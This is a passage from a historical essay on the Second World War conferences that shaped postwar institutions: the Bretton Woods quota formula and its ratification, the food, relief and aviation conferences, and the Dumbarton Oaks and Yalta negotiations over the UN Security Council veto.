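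The Americans and British might well have managed to draft a plan for the Bank in July without the Atlantic City meeting, though they would have had less time and 42 other delegations present. Schuler (2019), in *The 75th anniversary of Bretton Woods … and Atlantic City*, writes that they found their ideas on the Bank close enough to put a draft together quickly. *Just Before Bretton Woods*, the Center for Financial Stability's collection of documents from the meeting, which Schuler co-edited, comes with the probably overstated claim that the Bank might never have existed without the Atlantic City draft.

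### Who ran the conference

Morgenthau presided, and the delegates divided into three commissions. White chaired the first, on the Fund; Keynes the second, on the Bank; and Eduardo Suárez of Mexico the third, on other kinds of financial cooperation. The New Zealand Government's *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference* (1944), its delegation's report to parliament, describes how each delegation had one vote in each commission. Committees and subcommittees did the detailed work and reported upward, and no decision counted until the full conference had adopted it. Governments were not obliged to join the institutions their delegates had helped to design.

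Mikesell, who belonged to the technical secretariat, calls this "a facade of democratic procedure". American technicians guided the drafting, some from the secretariat and others as advisers to the American delegation, and in practice "it did not matter which hat they wore". When a delegation's proposal conflicted with the positions agreed beforehand, these technicians were well placed to keep it out of the text. Edward Bernstein, White's deputy at the Treasury, did much to help him run the first commission, according to a preface published by the Cato Institute. The division of labor also left Keynes chairing the commission on the Bank while White chaired the one on the Fund, which Keynes had been negotiating for a year. Mikesell was writing fifty years later and from incomplete records, but he had no obvious reason to belittle a success he had worked on.

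New Zealand's experience shows that a small delegation could obtain an interpretation of the agreement without changing its text. It objected to the fees on borrowing, which rose with the size and age of the debt, because countries that used the Fund exactly as intended would also have to pay them. The conference kept the fees. New Zealand and others then asked whether members would have to abolish exchange control, and were assured that they could keep a complete system of it as long as they did not use it to hold up payments for current trade.

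The delegates put off choosing a location for the two institutions, and they could not agree on how closely the Fund's directors should manage it. Keynes wanted international civil servants in charge, and White wanted representatives of governments. Both men could accept the wording in the Articles, under which the directors would work "in continuous session" but meet as often as business required. Officials settled the location and the directors' role on American terms at Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946. The Articles also left unclear how far the Fund could refuse to lend to a member that stayed within its borrowing limits.

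### Gold and the dollar

The Joint Statement expressed exchange rates in gold, while the Articles let each member state its currency's value in either gold or United States dollars "of the weight and fineness in effect" on 1 July 1944. In the New Zealand report's example, New Zealand could declare that £10 10s of its money equaled either one ounce of gold or $35. The two statements meant the same thing because the United States valued an ounce of gold at $35.

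The negotiators made a similar change to how reserves were measured. The Americans had written "free foreign exchange", and Keynes had substituted currencies convertible into gold. The Joint Statement used his wording for one of its rules on repaying the Fund. At Bretton Woods, the rule that set each member's gold payment referred to its holdings of "gold and U.S. dollars". Few currencies other than the dollar are likely to have met Keynes's test in 1944, so the new wording probably made little immediate difference, but it put one country's currency into an international treaty.

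Every other member could devalue against the dollar, but the United States could not devalue against all of them without changing the official price of gold, which required Congress's approval. Hardly anybody worried about this at the time. Mikesell writes that in 1944 it seemed inconceivable that the dollar would ever need to fall. In Mikesell's view, Keynes's bancor would not have avoided the problem, because Keynes defined it in gold too.

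Economists were already turning against gold by then. In *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders*, Bitsen argues that a system less centered on gold could have served American interests as well. American power therefore does not fully explain the choice of a gold-centered system.

### The quota formula

In mid-April 1943 White called Mikesell to his office and asked for a formula based on each country's gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. He did not say how to weight them, but he did specify some of the results. He wanted a total of about $10 billion, with about $2.9 billion for the United States, about half as much for Britain and its colonies, slightly less than Britain's share for the Soviet Union, and somewhat less again for China. Roosevelt and Hull, his Secretary of State, had already agreed on this order. White said he did not care where France ranked.

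Mikesell needed four days. Only the United States and Britain had official figures for national income, so he estimated the others from wages, family budgets and tax data. He admits to "a certain amount of freedom" with these estimates. After dozens of trials he arrived at this:

Quota = (2% of national income + 5% of gold and dollar holdings + 10% of average imports + 10% of the largest variation in exports) × (1 + average exports ÷ national income)

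Suppose an imaginary country had a national income of $10 billion, $1 billion in gold and dollars, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and exports that had varied by up to $400 million. Its income would add $200 million to the quota, its gold and dollars $50 million, its imports $100 million and the variation in its exports $40 million. The multiplier of 1.1 would raise the total from $390 million to $429 million. If Mikesell had guessed an income of $15 billion instead, the quota would have been about $523 million. A country's place in the ranking could thus depend on an estimate that nobody was able to check.

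Even so, the formula did not give White everything he wanted. It gave China $350 million, and a proper calculation would have given France $700 million to $800 million. The Treasury's first list covered eleven countries and left France out. In January 1944 the Treasury raised China to $600 million and put France at $500 million.

| Country | White's instruction, April 1943 | Formula, June 1943 | Committee's report, July 1944 |
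|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Britain | About half the American quota | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Soviet Union | Just under Britain | $763 million | $1.2 billion |
| China | Somewhat less than the Soviet Union | $350 million | $550 million |
| France | None | $700–800 million | $450 million |

The quotas for all 44 countries totaled $8.8 billion. Each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, which gave the United States about 28 percent of the votes if every country joined. White's 1943 draft had limited any one country to 20 percent. Mikesell recalls that the conference finally returned China's quota to $600 million, but he may be thinking of the Bank, where China agreed to increase its subscription.

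At Bretton Woods the quotas went to a committee of 15 countries under Fred Vinson, who later succeeded Morgenthau at the Treasury. White told Mikesell to keep the formula secret, although copies were already circulating. More than half the delegates present objected to their figures, and some demanded to know where the numbers came from. Mikesell talked for twenty minutes about the factors involved without revealing the formula. After a long silence, Louis Rasminsky of Canada, who had promised the Americans his support, said he was satisfied and moved to accept the list.

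Pierre Mendès-France, the head of the French delegation, stopped Mikesell in the hotel's main hall to ask how France could rank below China. Morgenthau came over and explained that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place, which enraged Mendès-France. The French quota did not change.

Mikesell thinks the secrecy was a mistake, and that publishing the formula would have produced better figures and avoided much mistrust. It would also have shown everyone that the ranking was decided before the formula. His criticism of the design is stronger. One number fixed what a member paid, what it could borrow and how many votes it had, although a country might reasonably want a high figure for one purpose and a low one for another. South Africa and Venezuela, which held plenty of gold and dollars, asked for small quotas to keep their payments down.

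### What the other delegations won

The Soviet Union gained most. Its Fund quota rose by a third from the January list, to $1.2 billion. It also wanted to pay less gold because the war had badly damaged the country, and to change its exchange rate without permission because the rate did not affect its foreign trade. Its delegates hardly dared act without consulting Moscow. Emanuel Goldenweiser, a Russian-born Federal Reserve economist quoted by Mikesell, thought they were struggling with English while fearing a firing squad at home.

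The Soviet delegates refused to subscribe more than $900 million to the Bank, although the United States wanted subscriptions to match the Fund quotas. To keep the total at $8.8 billion and prevent a Soviet withdrawal, White raised the American subscription from $2.75 billion to $3.175 billion, and Canada and China raised theirs. At the closing session Morgenthau announced that Moscow had just agreed to subscribe $1.2 billion, which raised the total to $9.1 billion. The Soviet Union later declined to join either institution.

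India held large sterling balances from its wartime sales to Britain and wanted to be able to spend them in any country. The British would accept this only for sterling earned in current trade. India's quota went up, but by less than it wanted, and the final record includes objections from India, Australia, France and Iran.

Latin American governments were able to obtain lower subscriptions to the Bank because the United States, Canada and China contributed more. Mikesell also made small changes to some Latin American quotas in the Fund when delegates brought him newer data.

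Norway accused the Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Switzerland owned by central banks, of helping Germany to move looted assets. Norway persuaded the conference to pass a resolution recommending that the bank be closed "at the earliest possible moment", but the bank is still open.

### Where the development aims came from

Bitsen contrasts Benn Steil's account of the origins of Bretton Woods, which emphasizes a single source, with Eric Helleiner's, which emphasizes several. Helleiner argues that the aim of helping poorer countries develop had roots in Latin America and elsewhere, as well as in Washington and London.

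Some of the American record supports him. White's staff had worked on an Inter-American Bank in 1940, before he drafted the Fund and the Bank. In January 1942 he proposed presenting his stabilization fund at the Rio conference of American republics. Sumner Welles wanted that conference to call for another of all the United and Associated Nations, but Morgenthau insisted on consulting countries outside the Americas first. According to the World Bank, other governments had also submitted their own proposals for an international bank before July 1944.

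According to the World Bank, Mexico, Chile, Brazil, China and India were among the active participants in Keynes's commission, and much of the discussion concerned the balance between reconstruction and development. The Mexican delegate attacked the rule that let each member veto the use of its currency for loans, but the rule stayed. He thought a rich country might use the veto simply to keep its capital at home.

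Mikesell offers the main evidence on the other side. He could recall few cases in which countries other than the United States and Britain changed the outcome, and he points out that the Bank's articles did not explicitly provide for lending to support economic and social development. The Bank took more than twenty years to become a development institution. This is strong evidence about who controlled the text in July 1944, but much weaker evidence about where the American officials had got their ideas, which is the subject of Helleiner's argument.

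### The British Parliament and the American loan

The agreement still needed approval at home. The US Congress passed the Bretton Woods Agreements Act in July 1945, but Britain did not approve the agreement until December.

Members of Parliament had debated the Joint Statement in May 1944. They worried about the Fund's powers, the future of the Empire's preferential tariffs, and a return to the gold standard, under which governments had tolerated unemployment to protect the exchange rate (Bailey, Bannerman and Schonhardt-Bailey, *Bretton Woods*). Keynes assured the Lords that the plan was nothing like a gold standard. Richard Stokes, a Labour member, asked who the experts behind the statement were, and the Chancellor replied that they were Keynes and Treasury officials (Hansard, 1944). Some members had hoped that Lend-Lease would continue for a while after the war.

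The United States ended Lend-Lease in August 1945. Keynes went to Washington in September to ask for $6 billion, preferably as a gift, and came back with a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 percent, repayable over fifty years. In return, Britain had to accept Bretton Woods and let other countries convert sterling earned in current trade into other currencies within a year of the loan agreement taking effect, instead of after the five-year transition it had obtained at Bretton Woods. Parliament, in turn, was unlikely to approve the Fund without the loan.

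Attlee, now Prime Minister, announced the terms on 6 December. Britain had to ratify by 31 December to be a founding member, and Parliament could not amend anything. Oliver Stanley, a Conservative, compared the debate to "a vanquished people discussing the economic penalties of defeat". The Conservative leaders told their members to abstain, but 47 voted against, as did 24 from the governing Labour Party. Bailey and colleagues give the vote on the Bretton Woods Bill as 345 to 98, but the Commons also dealt with the loan that day, and the figures may be from that vote. Most of the speakers in the Lords opposed the agreement, but the peers approved it by 90 votes to 8.

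Ministers did not claim to like the terms, which Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor, called "a strange and ironical reward" for Britain's war effort. British officials had spent two years helping to write the Articles and had won concessions on exchange rates and the transition, but the Labour majority and the need for dollars probably did more to get the Articles through Parliament.

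## What did the wartime conferences on food, relief and aviation show?

Bretton Woods was one of several functional conferences, each of which set up an institution for one practical field. The Allies had already created bodies for food and relief in 1943, and a conference on aviation followed in the last weeks of 1944. The procedure differed each time. For food, 44 governments met first and had the founding text written afterwards, while for relief, four governments wrote the text and then showed it to the others. The two governments that mattered most in aviation arrived at that conference without having settled their differences.

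### Food: a conference before a draft

Roosevelt called the first of these meetings, which ran from 18 May to 3 June 1943 at the Homestead Hotel in Hot Springs, Virginia. The delegates adopted recommendations on subjects including diets, farm credit, land tenure and fish, without committing anyone to pay for anything. They left the drafting of a constitution to an Interim Commission in Washington, chaired by Lester Pearson of Canada, to which each government could name a representative.

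The Commission had to write a constitution, persuade governments to accept it and work out what the new body should do. It also produced five technical reports for the first session. One covered forestry, which the Hot Springs delegates had left out and the Commission added with Roosevelt's support. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the Commission could not call that session until enough countries, above all the United States, had accepted the constitution. Delegates met in Quebec on 16 October 1945, more than 28 months after Hot Springs. Of the 45 countries entitled to be original members, 34 signed that day and ten joined later. Only the Soviet Union, which had attended Hot Springs and signed its final act, stayed out.

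Every government had a seat on the Commission, so nobody could complain that the great powers had written the text alone. This method was slow, but the delay mattered less for a body that mainly studied and advised than it would have for one that had to feed people.

### Relief: a draft by four governments

Work on relief had started earlier. The American Social Security Administration traces the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) to several wartime bodies: a British committee on surpluses, an inter-Allied committee on postwar needs, a British refugee agency in the Middle East and an American relief office.

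In January 1942 the Soviet ambassador in London proposed a relief organization that would assess needs and distribute supplies. He expected the United States to provide food and raw materials but gave it no seat. According to Kowalski's *Remarks on the genesis of UNRRA* (2017), this proposal spurred London and Washington to produce a competing plan. Dean Acheson, an Assistant Secretary of State, sent Hull a full draft in July 1942 after talks with Keynes and Frederick Leith-Ross, the British official in charge of relief planning. Acheson insisted on the word "rehabilitation" rather than "reconstruction" because the organization would help countries only until they could support themselves.

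The Soviet government wanted relief to require the consent of the country receiving it. The Americans objected that this would stop them from helping people in enemy countries, and that it might be unclear who could speak for a liberated country. The Americans accepted the principle in early 1943, and Acheson assured the Soviets that they would control distribution on their own territory.

#### The four-power committee

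All members would sit on UNRRA's Council, but a committee of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would run policy between its sessions. Britain wanted to add Canada, a major supplier of food, but the Soviet Union refused and the United States supported the refusal. In January 1943 Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, warned Acheson that such an exclusive committee could wreck the eventual Allied conference, since countries such as Norway and the Netherlands would provide much of the transport and supplies.

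The four governments kept their draft confidential until June. Once it was out, The Spectator (1943) expected complaints about the committee and thought the reply to them "clear enough". The smaller allies thought otherwise:

- The Netherlands questioned China's seat, since China was not an economic power and could not help to pay.
- Norway wanted a seat for itself.
- Belgium pointed to the Congo's contribution to the war.
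- Poland feared that the four would go on to direct the peace as well, and proposed that nine European allies share two seats in rotation.

Poland and Yugoslavia complained more quietly, in Kowalski's view because they urgently needed the aid.

In July the four powers considered insisting on their draft or enlarging the committee, but chose to reduce its powers. The table compares their drafts, as described by Kowalski and in JTA's *State Department Announces Allied Agreement on Relief and Rehabilitation Plan* and the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the British Ambassador (Halifax)* (1943), with the text in the Army Information School's *Agreement for UNRRA* (1946).

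| Question | Drafts, January–June 1943 | Agreement, November 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy between Council sessions | The committee has "full powers" | The committee makes emergency decisions only, and the Council can reconsider them |
| Special sessions of the Council | A majority of members can demand one | A third of members can demand one |
| New members | The committee can admit them between sessions | The Council admits them, unless it authorizes the committee to do so |
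| Removing the Director General | The committee decides unanimously | The Council decides, if the committee unanimously recommends it |

A government could now attend the committee when the business specially concerned it, but it could not vote. The four also kept control of the committee's membership, because any change needed all four votes. In 1945 they let in France and Canada. An attempt to add Australia, Brazil and Yugoslavia failed when the Soviet representative said he had not had time to consult Moscow.

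#### One percent of national income

Forty-four governments signed the agreement at the White House on 9 November 1943, and the Council met in Atlantic City the next day. It recommended that each member that had not been invaded contribute 1 percent of its national income for the fiscal year 1943, which came to $1.35 billion for the United States, $320 million for Britain and $77 million for Canada. All members shared the administrative costs.

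Eight months later the delegates at Bretton Woods fought over a quota formula they were not allowed to see. UNRRA's contribution rule was public and simple, and it did not affect votes, since each member had one in the Council. The United States had the same vote as Luxembourg, though it paid more than all the other members combined. *The Story of UNRRA* quotes the figures for final contributions that Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, gave the Commons in 1948: $2.7 billion from the United States, about $625 million from Britain and $139 million from Canada. Kowalski puts the British figure at $62.7 million, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

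The test of invasion also applied to recipients. India asked for help at Atlantic City during a famine, and the other delegates refused because no enemy had occupied India.

#### Vandenberg and the treaty question

The administration meant to join UNRRA by executive agreement. Senator Vandenberg protested when the draft came out in June 1943. He thought it pledged American resources without a clear limit, and that such a promise belonged in a treaty. According to Kowalski, other senators feared that everything the United States owned would become a reserve for UNRRA.

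Acheson and his colleagues negotiated with Vandenberg, Tom Connally and a third senator, Theodore Green, and wrote the senators' amendments into the agreement. Under the final Article V, a member contributes only "in so far as its appropriate constitutional bodies shall authorize", which for the United States meant Congress. In return, the senators dropped the demand for a treaty and accepted a joint resolution, which Congress passes like an ordinary law.

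In a recent precedent, the Senate had approved an agreement with Panama on property and bases by joint resolution, 40 votes to 29. Time reported that the Senate used a resolution because isolationists would almost certainly have defeated a treaty. With 69 senators voting, a treaty would have needed 46 votes for a two-thirds majority.

The administration signed the UNRRA agreement first and asked Congress afterwards. Fourteen other governments made their signatures subject to ratification or legislative approval, but the United States did not, as *The UNRRA Agreement and Congress* (1944) notes with some surprise. In the Senate debate of February 1944, Robert Taft, a Republican from Ohio, remarked that a colleague seemed to be proposing "a new kind of thing, an executive-congressional agreement". Taft saw that this implied a class of agreements that the President could make only with the approval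 of Congress.

The resolution became law on 28 March 1944, after the House passed it by about six to one and the Senate by about three to one. Congress attached conditions, one of which, Connally said, restricted UNRRA to relief. He added, "We exclude rehabilitation", although rehabilitation was part of UNRRA's name. Vandenberg told the Senate he could support the resolution because "we have tied down Dean Acheson", the US representative on the Council, and Herbert Lehman, the Director General. In June Congress voted the first $800 million.

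A three-to-one majority would also have been enough to approve a treaty. But the administration could not have known this in the summer of 1943, and Vandenberg might have voted against the original text. He had won control over the money, which seems to have mattered more to him than the form of the agreement. In 1919 Wilson had refused to let the Senate make comparable changes to the Covenant. Congress used a similar procedure for the Fund and the Bank in 1945.

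#### Ready but unable to start

UNRRA existed well before most of Europe was free, as its founders had intended, but Article VII of its founding agreement barred it from working in a war zone without the military commander's consent. In January 1945 five members of its mission to Greece complained that the great powers were treating it as an attachment to their armies. They wrote that Yugoslavia was fully liberated and had received nothing. The Anglo-American military relief section held the supplies, Tito questioned the need for that section in his country, and UNRRA's staff waited in Italy and Cairo. The early agreement had given UNRRA money and staff, but it still needed permission from governments and generals to use them.

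### Aviation: agreement on everything but the traffic

Before the war, airlines and governments bargained for landing rights country by country. The American invitation to Chicago proposed provisional world air routes, an interim council and talks on a new convention, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization's *International Civil Aviation Conference*. Representatives of 54 nations attended the meeting, which ran from 1 November to 7 December 1944 and led to the organization's creation.

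They argued in terms of "freedoms of the air", the rights that one country may grant to another's airlines. Take an American airline flying from New York to Paris by way of London:

1. It may fly over Ireland without landing.
2. It may land in Ireland for fuel or repairs, without picking up or setting down passengers.
3. It may carry passengers from New York to London.
4. It may carry passengers from London back to New York.
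5. It may sell seats between London and Paris, two foreign cities on its route.

The first two are rights of transit, and the other three are commercial.

The United States wanted a general exchange of these rights and open competition for passengers. Britain wanted limits on capacity, the number of flights or seats airlines could offer. Suppose 1,000 people a week wanted to cross the Atlantic. Under open competition, an American company with more aircraft might carry 800 of them. Under regulated capacity, governments or an international authority would fix the number of seats and divide them, perhaps equally. American factories had built large transport planes during the war while British factories concentrated on bombers and fighters, so each government wanted the rule that suited its airlines.

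Canada had proposed a compromise before the conference. Its draft convention of March 1944 offered the first four freedoms to any airline whose operations an international air authority had approved. *Back to the Future* (2024), by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, describes broad agreement on the draft but little progress at the conference in reconciling what it calls American "freedom in the air" and British "order in the air". The Americans also did not want an authority with much power over them. In his opening speech, Adolf Berle, who led their delegation, compared the air to the sea as a highway open to everyone but insisted that each country keep sovereignty over its own airspace, according to the newspaper report *Aviation Conference*.

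The Chicago Convention confirmed national sovereignty, provided for common technical rules and established ICAO. A separate agreement covered the two transit freedoms, and Britain said it would sign. Another covered all five freedoms, but Britain stayed out of this agreement, which never became the general rule. Countries therefore went back to negotiating commercial rights bilaterally, as Flying's *Commercial Aviation Turns 80* explains, and the United States and Britain made their deal at Bermuda in 1946. Berle told reporters that the conference had "advanced two decades in a single month" (Evening Post's *20 Years' Advance* (1944)), a fair description of its progress on navigation and safety but not on trade.

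Because ratification would take time, the conference also drew up an interim agreement that set up a provisional organization for up to three years. The United States accepted this agreement in February 1945 without a treaty vote, but the Senate did not consent to the convention itself until July 1946.

The Soviet Union accepted the invitation but withdrew just before the opening, publicly objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland. Takada, in *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order*, treats the Anglo-American clash as another serious problem for the conference. Britain and the United States reached a workable compromise, but the Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970.

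### Were these planned rehearsals?

The origins of the conferences suggest that they were not rehearsals for the United Nations, although they came in quick succession and involved many of the same governments and officials. Negotiations over relief had begun more than a year before Roosevelt called the food conference, partly in response to a Soviet proposal. Officials also changed the procedure each time, which they would be unlikely to have done if they had been testing it.

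American officials and legislators came to value the practice these negotiations gave them. In September 1943 Hull described the revised UNRRA draft as "a first and most important step" in international collaboration (*War Relief Body*), and the congressional committees that reported on UNRRA in 1944 stressed its importance for later cooperation. The State Department learned how to negotiate a text with senators before signing it, which it had never managed to do for the League.

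Smaller countries did best when the great powers needed something from them. Canada chaired the food commission, was the third-largest contributor to UNRRA and eventually joined its committee. At Chicago it mediated between Washington and London, which helped Montreal beat New York to become the seat of ICAO. Countries with less to offer obtained limits on the great powers' committee but no seats on it.

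The Soviet record gave more reason for concern. The Soviet Union sent delegates to Hot Springs and Bretton Woods but did not join FAO, the Fund or the Bank, and it did not attend the Chicago conference. It did join UNRRA, which sent it aid, let it decide how to distribute that aid at home, and gave it a veto over the membership of the governing committee.

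## What did the great powers settle at Dumbarton Oaks and leave for Yalta?

Between August and October 1944, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on most of the design of the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. They could not agree on whether a great power should vote on disputes in which it was involved. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that question at Yalta in February 1945.

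### Two rounds of talks

The Soviet government asked for two rounds of talks, presumably because it was still at peace with Japan, which China was fighting. American, British and Soviet delegates met from 21 August to 28 September, and the Americans and British then met the Chinese from 29 September to 7 October.

Edward Stettinius, who had succeeded Welles as Under Secretary of State, led the American group. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, led the British, with Jebb among his advisers. The Soviet delegate was Andrei Gromyko, the 35-year-old ambassador in Washington. TIME reported that American and British diplomats had expected someone more senior, and that some State Department officials concluded that Moscow attached little importance to the talks.

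Moscow had prepared for the talks. A New York Times dispatch in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes unpublished outlines by all three governments. The Soviet outline proposed an international air corps of volunteers and an organization concerned almost entirely with security (Dominion's *SECURITY AIMS*, 1944). The British rejected an international police force and wanted a joint military staff modeled on the one they already shared with the United States (Papers Past's *WORLD SECURITY LEAGUE*).

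The American draft of July became the working text. Small formulation groups reworked it, and a steering committee of the three chief delegates and a few advisers reviewed the results. Stettinius wrote in *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations* that the groups had a draft of the entire joint text by the eighteenth day, and that the committee then discussed it until after midnight. The talks then slowed. Gromyko needed about three days to exchange views with Moscow, and the delegations held no official meetings between 20 and 27 September while he and Cadogan waited for instructions.

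The Chinese had much less influence. They had submitted a plan that mentioned racial equality, and Cadogan saw nothing in it that would cause difficulty. Their chief delegate, Wellington Koo, received the finished text when the Chinese round of talks opened and asked for the weekend to read it. On 7 October he, Stettinius and Cadogan signed a text identical to the one Gromyko had signed nine days earlier. China proposed three additions, and in March 1945 it was still asking Washington to send them to the governments invited to the San Francisco conference.

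### What the four governments agreed

The main provisions appear in DFAT's *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1944), a copy published by the Australian foreign ministry:

- A Security Council of eleven members. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and, "in due course", France have permanent seats, and the Assembly elects the other six for two-year terms. All members of the organization must carry out the Council's decisions.
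- A General Assembly in which each member has one vote. It can discuss questions of peace and make recommendations, but it cannot on its own initiative make recommendations on a matter that the Council is handling.
- An Economic and Social Council of eighteen elected members, which works under the Assembly and decides by simple majority.
- An international court, whose statute would be that of the existing Permanent Court of International Justice or a new one based on it.
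- A secretariat under a Secretary-General, whom the Assembly elects on the Security Council's recommendation.
- Armed forces that members make available at the Security Council's call. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, advises the Council and directs the forces.

Several of these provisions came out of trades. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to the new organization doing economic and social work, and the Americans and British accepted a power to expel members. Stettinius wanted a paragraph on human rights, but only a phrase survived, in the part on economic and social cooperation.

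The proposed international air force was a smaller problem than the newspapers suggested. In late August Stettinius asked Gromyko whether he meant a new uniform with its own insignia, and Gromyko replied, "Not at all". According to Stettinius, in *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State*, Gromyko wanted each of the four powers to provide aircraft that the Council could use immediately, without waiting days for a government's permission. Stettinius answered that the American Constitution made this difficult because Congress has the power to declare war.

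Under the compromise, members would hold national air contingents ready for joint action, within limits set by special agreements. Governments still had to negotiate those agreements, and each signatory had to ratify them by its own constitutional process. The delegates also postponed deciding who would command the forces.

### The questions they left open

#### A great power's vote in its own dispute

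Gromyko told Stettinius in August that the four powers had to remain unanimous in every case, including disputes to which one of them was a party. Stettinius said that the American public would not accept a plan under which a party could vote on its own case, and Cadogan agreed with him. Gromyko suggested finding general language and dealing with the matter later. Cadogan suggested letting the Council ask a great power not to vote. If it insisted on voting, he said, the others would at least know where they stood.

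Roosevelt made the next attempt on the morning of 8 September, when he received Gromyko in his bedroom and told him that in America a husband and wife in trouble could state their case but never vote on it (Stettinius). He also said that the Soviet position would cause difficulty in the Senate. To help Gromyko at home, he offered to let the Council decide by a simple majority instead of the two thirds that the Americans had recently preferred. He ordered Stettinius to have the document signed by the end of the following week.

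Roosevelt then sent Stalin a message that repeated the comparison with husbands and wives. Stalin (1944), in *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, insisted on unanimity on all questions, "including those which directly relate to one of these nations". He wrote that the Soviet Union could not ignore "certain absurd prejudices" against it. To support his position, he also cited an earlier American suggestion of a special voting procedure for disputes involving a permanent member.

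The Western governments were less united than their delegates seemed. On 18 September several members of the American group gave Stettinius their own views on the question and an alternative proposal (*Memorandum for Mr. Stettinius* (1944)). Churchill later said he had not agreed with the original proposals at Dumbarton Oaks because he was anxious about the special position of the great powers.

#### Sixteen seats for the Soviet Union

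In August Gromyko also told the steering committee that Moscow might want membership for each of the sixteen Soviet republics. Each member would have one vote in the General Assembly, so the Soviet Union could have had sixteen. Stettinius asked him to withdraw the request and warned that pressing it could endanger the talks. Gromyko agreed not to mention it again at Dumbarton Oaks. Roosevelt was worried enough to write to Stalin about it on 31 August.

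At Yalta the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, asked for seats for three republics, "or at least two", naming Ukraine, White Russia (now Belarus) and Lithuania. He argued that they had been the first invaded and had suffered most in the war, and he compared them to the British Dominions. This put Churchill, who was determined to keep separate seats for Canada, Australia and the other Dominions, in a difficult position, and he expressed "great sympathy". Roosevelt said that additional votes for the larger nations might undermine the rule of one vote for each member.

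American officials drew up arguments against admitting any of the Soviet republics, the first being that none had signed the Declaration by United Nations (Office of the Historian's *List of Items Referred to Foreign Ministers*). The leaders nonetheless agreed that Britain and the United States would support seats for Ukraine and White Russia.

Roosevelt then worried about having only one American vote, and Churchill and Stalin both replied favorably when he asked about having more. The three leaders kept the arrangement secret, but about six weeks later the New York Herald Tribune discovered part of it and forced the White House to explain, as TIME's *International* reported. The United States then gave up the idea of extra votes for itself. Since the Assembly could only make recommendations, the two additional Soviet votes had little practical effect, and the secrecy probably did more harm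 than the votes.

#### Colonies and invitations

The Dumbarton Oaks proposals contained nothing on colonies or trusteeship, although the State Department's planners had worked on both since 1942. At Yalta the three leaders agreed that the five governments with permanent seats would consult on trusteeship before the United Nations conference. The State Department had to reassure France that these consultations would not deal with specific territories. Secretary of War Henry Stimson sent the department his views on trusteeship in January 1945, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to the discussions only under certain conditions.

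The delegates at Dumbarton Oaks also could not agree on the founding members. The Americans wanted to include the "Associated Nations", which had helped the Allies without signing the Declaration by United Nations. Several were Latin American republics that had broken relations with Germany but not declared war. At Yalta, the leaders settled this by inviting those that declared war by 1 March. The clause, reproduced by the European history archive CVCE, limited the offer to eight Associated Nations and Turkey.

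France was willing to join the sponsoring powers if it could propose amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks text, but the Soviet government refused to change the wording of the invitation. The other four powers sent the invitations on 5 March without France as a sponsor. Poland received no invitation because Moscow recognized one Polish government and the Western powers another.

### The Yalta voting formula

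On 13 September, with the talks still going on, the delegates had a draft compromise on voting. Roosevelt sent Stalin and Churchill a proposal on 5 December, and the British had accepted it by the middle of January. At Yalta, Stettinius, now Secretary of State, presented it with only a minor change in drafting. It has three rules:

1. Each member of the Council has one vote.
2. Decisions on procedure need seven votes out of eleven, from any members.
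3. All other decisions need seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. In decisions on peaceful settlement, however, a party to the dispute must abstain.

Seven was one vote more than the simple majority that Roosevelt had offered Gromyko and one fewer than a two-thirds majority would have required. Even if all five permanent members voted in favor, a decision needed the votes of two of the six elected members, so any five elected members could block it together.

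Stalin tested the proposal by asking what would happen if Egypt demanded the return of the Suez Canal, which Britain controlled. In this example, Egypt brings the dispute to the Council but has no seat there.

| Stage | What the Council decides | Does Britain vote? | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | For example, when and where to meet | Yes | Any seven of eleven |
| Peaceful settlement | Whether the dispute is likely to endanger peace; whether to recommend a method of settling it or ask the court for legal advice | No | Seven of the other ten, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France |
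| Enforcement | Whether the failure to settle is a threat to peace; whether to impose sanctions or use force | Yes | Seven of eleven, including Britain |

In a dispute between Egypt and Britain, Egypt could take part in the discussion, and Britain could not stop the Council from recommending arbitration. The recommendation would need the votes of the other four permanent members and three of the six elected ones, so an ally such as the United States could still block it. If Britain ignored the recommendation, the Council could not act against it without Britain's vote.

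Churchill used Hong Kong as an example. If China asked for its return, Britain and China, both permanent members, would have to abstain at the second stage. A recommendation would then need seven of the remaining nine votes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and France. At the third stage both parties would vote again, so Britain could veto any decision forcing it to give up the colony.

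Oddly, the rule let a great power block a peaceful settlement between other countries but not one in a dispute of its own. If Greece complained about Bulgaria and neither sat on the Council, all five permanent members would vote at every stage, and any of them could veto even a recommendation to negotiate.

The stages are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. A party to a dispute abstains from the vote on whether the dispute is *likely to endanger* peace, because that decision belongs to peaceful settlement. But a great power that is a party can veto a finding that the failure to settle the dispute *constitutes a threat* to peace, because that finding belongs to enforcement. The formula also did not define "procedural", a problem the smaller states took up at San Francisco.

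### Why Stalin accepted it

According to the minutes in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, Stalin apologized on 6 February for not having had time to study the Dumbarton Oaks proposals in detail. He doubted that China or Egypt would be satisfied with merely expressing an opinion, because they would want a decision. He also recalled that the League had expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, during its war with Finland, and that Britain and France had turned world opinion against it.

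The veto addressed part of this complaint, since under the new formula the Soviet Union could have blocked its own expulsion and any sanctions. But other countries could still have condemned it in the Assembly, and Stalin said his concern was this mobilization of opinion. Churchill conceded that this could happen to anyone, though he doubted that the three leaders would lead such an attack on one another.

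Stalin's larger fear was that the three powers would quarrel once their leaders were gone, perhaps in ten years. Roosevelt died two months after Yalta, and Churchill lost office in July.

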